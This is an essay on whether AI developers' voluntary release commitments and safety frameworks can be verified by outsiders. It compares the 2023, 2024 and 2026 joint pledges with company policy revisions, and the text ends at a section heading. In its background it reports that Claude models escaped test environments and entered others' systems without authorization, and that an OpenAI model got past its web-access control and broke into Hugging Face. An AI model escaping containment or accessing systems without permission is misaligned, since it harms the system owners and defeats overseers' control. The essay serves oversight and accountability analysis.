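# Can AI developers' commitments to responsible release be verified?

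## What developers promise about releasing AI models, and what checking a promise requires

Companies that build large AI models typically make public promises to test each new model for dangerous abilities, publish the results, add protections or hold the model back if the results are bad, and give people other than engineers a say. Governments have gathered some of these promises into voluntary joint pledges, at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. Most of the leading developers have signed at least one. Whether an outsider could tell that a signatory had broken a promise depends on how the promise is worded and who holds the evidence.

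### Who decides on a release, and under what rules

A release decision is a company's choice to offer a model to users, limit it to some of them, delay it or withhold it. In the United States, no one outside the company has a formal say in this choice. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day window in which developers can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but it did not give the government authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

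At a large developer, the chief executive or a few senior people usually decide whether to release a model, with advice from an internal safety team and some board oversight. The European Union has tried to make this division of labour explicit. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign four responsibilities for risk, which are roughly: oversight (supervising the whole process from the top), ownership (managing the risk), support and monitoring (helping and watching the risk's owners), and assurance (checking that the process works). DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, explains that developers must also describe this allocation in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

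A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards, and who decides. Companies began publishing them in September 2023. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. A model crosses one common threshold when it could give someone with little training real help in making a biological weapon.

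When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card), a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. An outsider can start checking whether the company followed its rules by comparing the system card with the framework, though the company wrote both.

### The joint pledges

President Biden's White House collected the first joint pledge in July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* come to eight. Signatories promise to:

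1. red-team their models, meaning attack them on purpose to find faults, with both their own staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
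7. do research on societal risks such as bias;
8. build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

A scope clause limits commitments that mention particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" that the company has produced. For the July signers, the threshold was slightly different: the industry frontier at the time. A cheaper model, or a new one that only equals the company's best, is not covered. The text gives no measure of overall power, so the company must judge that too. The duties to red-team and report also apply only to public releases, not to internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model before or without releasing it.

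The 2023 text does not provide for enforcement. It has no deadline, no body to receive complaints and no penalty. The companies state that they intend the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force. None of the eight commitments is a promise to withhold a model.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies set their own thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them. No outside body enforces the pledge, but the promise to publish a framework is easy to check because anyone can see whether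 a company has published one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. By that count, eight of the twenty signatories had published none by December 2025.

The third pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The White House also calls it its Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. The pledge followed a summer in which Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models getting out of test environments onto the internet and entering other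 people's systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. In the best known, an OpenAI model got past the mechanism meant to keep it off the web and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The signatories accept four "layers of controls and audits", described in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). First, each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and to make sure that the models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that problems are fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee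 of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the first three layers and oversees the repairs.

The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson describing "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry" and Trump predicting that the companies would be "policing each other". According to the signed text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the agreement a start.

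Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of the pledge's practices when they signed. Finding one of those practices in place next year will therefore show that the company kept that part of its word, but not that the pledge changed anything.

The signatories' public progress so far is mostly a set of deadlines. A federal task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October, has 120 days (until mid-February 2027) to do its work, and commissioned a report that will cover "model control and accountability" among other topics (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told the labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December its members met the six signatories, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns,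 and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and to announce how it will put its technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also "will aim to" have had its independent board committee meet and review compliance.

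Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no set deadline for finishing. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse called the deadlines binding but also reported that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The deadlines seem better described as voluntary until someone announces a consequence for missing them.

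A still newer statement, the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026, grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland. LaCasse named Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. One of the ten principles is that developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that drafted them, wrote in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system.

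### What it takes to check a promise

Verifying a promise means obtaining evidence that shows whether the developer kept it. A commitment is verifiable if someone outside the company could obtain that evidence.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the company had kept its word than if it hadn't. For evidence E, this is the ratio P(E | kept) / P(E | broken). Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 95% of companies that tested a model properly would write "we tested this model extensively" in its system card, and so would 90% of companies that cut corners. The ratio is about 1.06, so an outsider who was 50% confident that the tests took place would become only 51% confident after reading the sentence. Now suppose that 80% of the careful companies, but only 2% of the careless ones, could publish a signed letter from an outside laboratory with the dates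 of its tests and the version of the model. The ratio is 40, and the letter would raise the same outsider's confidence from 50% to about 98%.

A promise can fail this test in two ways. Sometimes only the company has the relevant facts, which could be solved by giving auditors access to them. In other cases, the wording is so loose that no fact would count as a breach, so access would not help.

How hard the evidence is to get depends on what sort of thing the company promised.

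| Kind of promise | The company undertakes to | What would show a breach | Who holds the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | publish something | a missing or late document, or a required item left out | anyone who looks |
| Procedure | carry out a step | test logs, contracts or dates showing that the step did not happen | the company, and any outsider it hired for the step |
| Decision | act in a set way if a condition is met | a test result over the threshold, and a release without the promised safeguard | the company holds the result; the release itself is usually public |
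| Influence | let certain people or principles affect the outcome | minutes, drafts and emails showing that nobody asked them, or that their view could not have mattered | the company and the people concerned |

An outsider can see that a report exists without learning whether it is true. A company can therefore keep a promise to disclose its test results even if it ran the tests badly.

A decision promise is hard to check because outsiders usually can't tell whether its condition was met. A company that promises to hold back any model that crosses a threshold, and then reports that no model has crossed it, may have kept its promise. It may also have chosen easy tests or stopped testing early. In either case, the public sees only that the company released the model and said it was below the threshold. The public gets good evidence of whether the company keeps its promise only when the company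 admits that a model crossed the threshold, or when someone else tests the model.

Influence is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If an ethicist objects and the model ships anyway, the executives may have listened carefully and disagreed. If the ethicist has no objection, there is no visible effect to check. Minutes can prove that someone attended and spoke, but not that it affected the decision. The evidence that exists tends to come out by accident. On the day of the 2026 signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails, and no system card would have included what it reported.

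### Four sentences from the pledges

The four sentences below come from the joint pledges, except the decision promise, which comes from a signatory's own page on its commitments.

Under the sixth commitment of 2023, companies promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". This is a relatively good disclosure promise, because anyone can check online whether a company has broken it by releasing a model without a report. But the company can answer that the model was too minor to be "significant", or that it was not "within scope" because it was not more powerful overall than the company's last one. The promise is even looser about what the reports must contain. They should include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", so leaving one out is not necessarily a breach.

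The 2026 Joint Commitment requires "robust internal controls" to monitor models. This is a promise about procedure, and a company with no controls would clearly break it. But all six signatories have some controls, so whether they comply depends on what "robust" means. If a signatory's model escaped its test environment, the company could reply that its controls were robust and the model escaped by a route nobody had foreseen, and nothing in the text would prove it wrong. The 2023 commitments have the same problem with "appropriate". They require companies to keep unreleased weights in "an appropriately secure environment" and to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". A company could claim to meet the second requirement with any amount of engagement, including none.

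(A neighbouring clause in the 2026 text is tougher than it looks. Companies are to make sure that none of their models breaks into a system or reaches one it was not meant to reach. Read literally, that is a promise about results. A single intrusion would break it, and the victim would have the evidence in its own logs. In the December statement, though, similar words describe the purpose of the monitoring, and a company could argue that it had promised the monitoring and not the result.)

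The Seoul pledge is an obvious example of a decision promise, and companies carry it out through their own frameworks. In Anthropic's version, given in its *Voluntary commitments*, the company "will implement additional safeguards" for securing and releasing a model once it reaches "certain capability thresholds". Anthropic would break this promise if a model tested above a threshold and the company released it without adding any safeguards. But the sentence alone specifies little, because any extra safeguard, however small, counts as "additional", and readers have to consult the underlying policy to find out which thresholds count. Anthropic published that policy in September 2023 and last updated it in February 2026, so anyone checking a release has to know which version applied that day. A company that may rewrite its rule before a release can always avoid breaking it, although it may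 have good reasons for the rewrite.

The seventh commitment of 2023 contains the purest influence promise: "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". It is difficult to describe conduct that would violate this, because a company could dismiss half the team and maintain that the remaining half had more power than before. A company could instead promise that its trust and safety team may delay any release by two weeks, and that it will publish a notice each time the team does so. An outsider could catch a company breaking that promise. It would no longer be a pure influence promise but a mixture of procedure and disclosure, which is probably the only way to make influence checkable.

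The December deadlines also made the third layer of the Joint Commitment easier to check. The promise to "partner with an independent external auditor" had no date, but companies must now "hire an external auditor" by 31 December, so on 1 January it will be clear whether each has a contract. The remaining weakness is the word "auditor". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the agreement does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, agree on a narrow scope, receive a favourable report and still meet its commitment in full. Desai's own firm sells audits of this kind and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the agreement.

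### Three views

People who accept all this still disagree about what would make the promises checkable. One view is that published company rules are enough, because journalists, researchers, customers and a developer's own staff can hold it to the thresholds and procedures it has written down, and the rules can improve as the science does. A second view is that only auditors with access to a company's records, staff and models can tell whether it kept a promise, because the decisive evidence is inside the company. A third view is that promises become checkable only when a law such as California's SB 53 attaches duties and penalties to them, because a company can rewrite a voluntary rule or dismiss an auditor it invited. People who hold these views disagree about facts as much as principle, including how much the public record already shows, whether any commitment has ever changed a release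 decision, whether social scientists, ethicists and policy staff have a real say, and whether anyone can show that the model a company tested is the one it released.

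## The case that companies' own published rules are enough

People who think published rules are enough point to the developers' expertise, the speed at which the rules have to change, and the exposure that comes with putting a promise in writing. Their case doesn't require AI developers to be unusually honest. Three of the best-known safety frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and all three companies have rewritten theirs at least once.

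### The developers' case

Companies' claim to expertise is strongest for the thresholds that are hardest to judge. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose help a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Finding out whether a model has reached that point requires access to it without its safeguards and enough skill to get its best work out of it. For some thresholds, much of the evidence is a by-product of the company's own work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one at the point where AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google may judge this partly by the pace of its own research, because it doesn't expect any outside group to put much more effort into such research than it does.

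Anthropic's history gives the argument from speed some support. Its first policy, of September 2023, required the company to test its models every three months, spend 1% of compute on elicitation (the work of getting a model to show what it can do) and keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and the danger point. By October 2024 the company had loosened or dropped all three requirements. It explained that the three-month timetable had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that the science of testing could not yet support a precise buffer. A law passed in 2023 with the same numbers would have tied every developer to a method that Anthropic itself gave up thirteen months later.

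The argument from exposure depends on who has access to which information. Anthropic now shares its unredacted Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose, with at least 200 employees. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. A journalist who receives a leaked memo can compare it with a written rule. Rivals can use the rules too. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more costly, which would be hard to do if competitors kept their safeguards secret.

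Some evidence suggests that writing rules down makes a company check itself. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) used its policy's change log to list four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished a round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and run others that were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. No outsider could have found these lapses, and a company that only wanted to look good would have kept quiet, so the list is decent evidence that somebody at Anthropic had compared its conduct with the policy. But Anthropic considered all four lapses minor, and a company's willingness to admit small faults is weak evidence that it would admit a large one. It also dealt with three of the four at least partly by changing the policy. After the late tests, for example, it extended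 the interval between tests to six months.

The White House defended self-regulation more bluntly when six companies signed the joint pledge in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump, who had vowed that morning not to "stifle" the technology, praised "tremendous self-policing" and compared the one-page document to "a constitution". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made the commercial argument, saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." By this argument, a company whose products hurt people loses customers, so it already has a reason to be careful. That is a fair point about harms that customers notice and can trace to a supplier, but it is much weaker for the harms that safety frameworks cover, such as a biological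 attack, because most of the victims would never have been customers.

The developers mostly stop short of the White House's position. Anthropic writes that the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which arguments for a model's safety are good enough. Its chief executive, Amodei, later proposed principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Google says some of its safeguards will do society much good only if the whole industry adopts them. Both companies seem to regard their own rules as the best arrangement available for now.

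Even if all three arguments are right, they do not show that companies' own published rules are enough. Companies' expertise is a reason to let them write the thresholds, but not to make them the only judges of whether a model has crossed one. The need for speed is a reason to let the rules change, but a company can change a rule quickly and still announce the change a month ahead. The risk of exposure deters companies only from breaches that somebody can see, so its value depends on how much public evidence a release leaves.

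### A release, step by step

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model that might be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Google DeepMind promises to assess each new frontier model fully before first releasing it outside the company. Testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that users are likely to add later. Google fully assesses a later version of the same model only if it judges that the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion, and it may skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

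Next, the company compares the results with its thresholds. These are written descriptions, not scores, so somebody has to decide whether the test results fit them. A model reaches Google's biological threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the real ones, as an early warning. If a model sets off an alert but Google concludes that it is still far from the real threshold and that the risks are acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold.

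If the model has crossed the threshold, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic calls its current set "ASL-3 protections", after the AI Safety Levels in earlier versions of its policy. They include classifiers (programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways to get around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights. Google's list is similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level.

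The company then judges how much risk is left. Google requires a model over a critical threshold to have a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. Google admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

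Then somebody signs off, and the company publishes its account.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who prepares the decision | internal experts, with comments from other staff | the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that makes recommendations | legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | the company's leadership | "the appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't identify |
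| Who oversees the decision | the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, usually told afterwards | a committee of the board | not specified |
| What the company promises to publish | Risk Reports, and analyses of much more capable new models | its findings, with each frontier release | nothing for the public in the framework itself; it "aims" to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |

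(The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body separate from the shareholders that elects most of Anthropic's directors.)

Google publishes model cards, but a reader could not use its framework to hold it to that practice. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at the institute GovAI, is positive about the latest version overall but criticizes its governance section for omitting who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Outsiders cannot show that a release went ahead without the required approval if they don't know whose approval it needed.

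An outsider following the imaginary model would see its release and, usually, a selection of its test results. Some of the safeguards would be visible too, because users run into the classifiers and researchers can try to get past them, but the protection of the weights would not. The sign-off leaves the least public evidence. None of the three frameworks requires the company to publish the date of an approval, the name of the person who gave it, or any objections. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must share their decision and the internal feedback with the board and the trust, but don't have to share them with the public.

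Companies sometimes choose to publish a record of the steps in the middle. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's judgement of the remaining risk as a chain of numbered claims. One is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that shows up across many situations and that Anthropic has missed. Readers can't verify this from the report, but they can challenge the reasoning and return to the claim if it turns out to be false. OpenAI has published the date on which it compared a model with a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, it announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold.

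A framework also can't show whether the people it relies on are still there. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Someone who had only the published framework could not have worked out which account was right.

### What the companies changed, and why

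The main objection to relying on published rules is that a company can rewrite its own promises, and companies often do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google's. By the end of April 2026, Anthropic was on version 3.2 and Google on 3.1. In July, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The changes vary a lot, though, and some made the rules stricter.

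The change whose timing looks worst is small. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, effective on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 protections. At the end of March, it had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built a model at the level below. That commitment would have come due with Claude Opus 4.

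Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. It argued that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It concluded that the few employees who could steal a model add little to the risk. On the tests, it said that dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in distinct levels, so it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

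Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In 2024 it still described this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The new version splits that commitment into two columns of a table, one for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

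The columns differ most clearly on models that can automate AI research. In the industry column, Anthropic recommends security roughly at level 4 on the think tank RAND's five-level scale, so that even well-resourced states would struggle to steal the weights. In its own column, it promises ambitious research projects on security, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, and Risk Reports with outside review. Google likewise recommends level 4 at its highest threshold, but emphasises that the field as a whole must adopt it.

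Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. This is a serious argument about what a developer ought to do, and it could well be right, but its effect on verification is a separate question.

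An appendix to the policy keeps some promises to delay, but they depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. To show a breach, an outsider would need to prove what Anthropic believed about its rivals. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these conditions applies, and will have to use its judgement.

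The rewrite also added promises that are much easier to check. Anthropic must now publish Risk Reports on a schedule, report on whether it met the goals in a public roadmap, and discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report. These new promises cover disclosure and procedure, while Anthropic gave up most of a promise about what it would decide, so the policy became weaker but easier to check. That might count as progress to someone who mainly wants outsiders to be able to catch a broken promise, but not to someone who valued the old policy because it might one day have stopped a dangerous model.

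Later versions both tightened and loosened the rules. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4, of 8 July, requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from a public report. It also guarantees at least 200 employees access to the fully unredacted reports, rather than all regular-clearance staff as before, because some of the information was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

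The most consequential edit in version 3.4 may be to the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic crosses this threshold if a model replaces all of its researchers at competitive cost, or if the company observes a "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the rate of progress. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its usual pace this year for another reason, such as a chip shortage, but AI tools bring it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but an observer sees no acceleration. Under the new wording, this doesn't count. Anthropic explains that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend is a reason to expect more of the same. It had already clarified the threshold in April, and it admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each clarification is defensible, but outsiders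 checking whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold have had to learn three definitions in five months.

OpenAI made its best-known change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". The new framework allows it to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and to consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival has already released something similar. This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before them. However, the clause about rivals was new. It lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protections.

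OpenAI's reason is that such a release by a rival would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm than before. To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has happened, judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition for outsiders because it gives them a dated record of a judgement that would otherwise be private. If OpenAI weakened a safeguard on these grounds without saying so, a leaked memo showing the change would be enough to prove a breach.

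In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic compared the two versions and credited the new one with a clearer structure and with covering misaligned models used inside the company. But the critic objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment." This seems right, and the problem has little to do with rivals, since a company that can call almost any safeguard sufficient hardly needs a clause that lets it lower the requirement.

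Google's and Anthropic's frameworks also allow for comparisons with rivals. When Google judges the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less protected, in which case its own release adds little danger. It doesn't promise to tell anyone when this changes its decision. If such a comparison plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must explain how the comparison affected the assessment. Of the three companies, Google would find it easiest to rely on a rival's weaker safeguards without outsiders noticing.

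Google's latest revision, version 3.1 of April 2026, mostly made the rules stricter. For models over its misuse thresholds, it raised the recommended security from level 2 on RAND's scale to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also introduced lower "tracked" thresholds to catch risks that are significant but not yet severe, because Google said these can appear before a model reaches a critical threshold. Frontier Risk pointed out that this was the only version Google had released without a press release, although the company added a section on it to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) of the previous version. A model can still pass without meeting the stricter security level if Google decides that its security is adequate on other grounds, for instance because it matches the security that applies to similar models.

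### When a rewrite defeats verification

A company can rewrite its rules to hide a breach or to avoid one. Hiding a breach works only if readers don't know which rule applied on the day of a release. Dated versions show which one did, and Anthropic and Google both list theirs. Anthropic also publishes redlines, which mark every changed word, for most of its updates. Outsiders keep their own records, including AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a public archive of AI laws and policies, so a company that quietly altered an old version would run a real risk of getting caught.

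Dated versions of a company's rules don't help when the company avoids a breach by changing the rule first. Suppose it sees a model approaching a threshold, relaxes the rule, and then releases the model in compliance with the new text. An outsider who compares the release with the rule will find no violation, just as they would if the company had revised the rule for innocent reasons. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a company that keeps inconvenient promises from one that drops them.

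The two differ in the order of three dates: when the company first had reason to expect that a model would trigger the rule, when it changed the rule, and when it released the model. Suppose a company relaxes a rule on 1 March and releases a model on 1 May. If the first worrying test result came in on 15 April, the company changed the rule without knowing that it would matter so soon. If the result came in on 15 February, the company excused itself from a rule it had reason to expect would apply. The public usually knows only the dates of the change and the release, which are the same in both cases.

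Sometimes the gap is so short that the missing date hardly matters. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first applying it. It had been publishing plans for the protections since October 2024, so when it made the change it must have known that a model might soon need them. The timing doesn't make its reason a bad one. People often discover flaws in a rule when they try to comply with it, so honest revisions also tend to come just before a deadline. But nobody outside Anthropic can now find out whether it would have met the standard as it stood on 13 May.

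Version 3.0 is harder to interpret. Two weeks before it took effect, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Although this looks suspicious, the change probably didn't spare Anthropic its nearest obligation. Crossing the old threshold would have required the company to set out the risks that a misaligned model posed and explain how it had reduced them. It had already published a largely similar report on Opus 4.6, and its ASL-3 security was in place. The change did remove more demanding duties that were further off, and an outsider can't tell how far off they were.

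OpenAI's case is unusual because the company published all the relevant dates. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework. It said that models had become riskier to develop and test internally, and that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) added that most of that document dated back to 2023, and that models were now reaching levels that had been only hypothetical then. The planned rewrite did not spare OpenAI a Critical finding. Although critics of self-regulation predict that rules will come up for revision when they first apply, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical under the existing framework.

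The weak point was in the text of the 2025 framework. For a Critical model, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it left OpenAI to write that standard. A company in that position can end its own halt by finishing a document, without revising its promise.

A company's stated reason for changing its policy is most useful when it predicts what the company will do. Anthropic justified version 3.0 by the danger of rivals racing ahead, and said that it had not yet faced this. If that was the real reason, the company should keep meeting roughly its old standards until a competitor forces it to lower them, and the Risk Report that records the change should contain the analysis of competitors that the policy then requires. If a future report shows protections well below the old standard and gives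 no such analysis, the reason was probably a pretext. Anyone can check this from published documents, although an answer may take years. A reason such as "greater flexibility" deserves much less weight because it doesn't imply any particular behavior that outsiders could check.

The other test is whether a company applies its rules once they work against its interests. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market listing. On 2 December, Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current. If the report is right, the company applied a text that had been public for about four months, at a time when it had an obvious motive to change it.

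A record that could tell an honest revision from an escape would need to contain:

1. every version of the rules, with its date and a redline, in the hands of someone other than the company;
2. the date on which somebody inside the company first proposed each change;
3. the test results that the company had by then for every model it was training;
4. for the first release after a change, an account of what the old version would have required.

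A notice period would offer some of the same protection. If a weaker rule did not take effect until 90 days after publication, a company could not use it for a model that was a week from release. A company could also keep any model already in training under the rules in force when training began. Anthropic's policy includes neither measure, and allows the company to publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Google promises a review at least once a year but no advance notice of changes.

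None of this looks very hard to do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* already preserves the original wording of old goals. One entry shows a goal for finding weaknesses in the company's safeguards, which it set in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, completed on 6 October and removed from the roadmap on 19 October. OpenAI's August announcement showed that a company can publish a threshold finding within a day. The third item is harder. A company could deposit its test results under seal on the day it changed a rule, to be opened after the release. The seal would prove that nobody had altered the results since, but somebody else would need to know which tests the company had run to confirm that it had deposited all of them.

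## The case for auditors with access inside the company

Only a company's own records can show which tests it ran before a release, or whether it kept most of its other promises about procedures and decisions. People who want auditors inside AI companies base their case on this. They don't have to assume that companies lie, because a careful company and a careless one can publish the same summary.

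### From verifiable claims to audits

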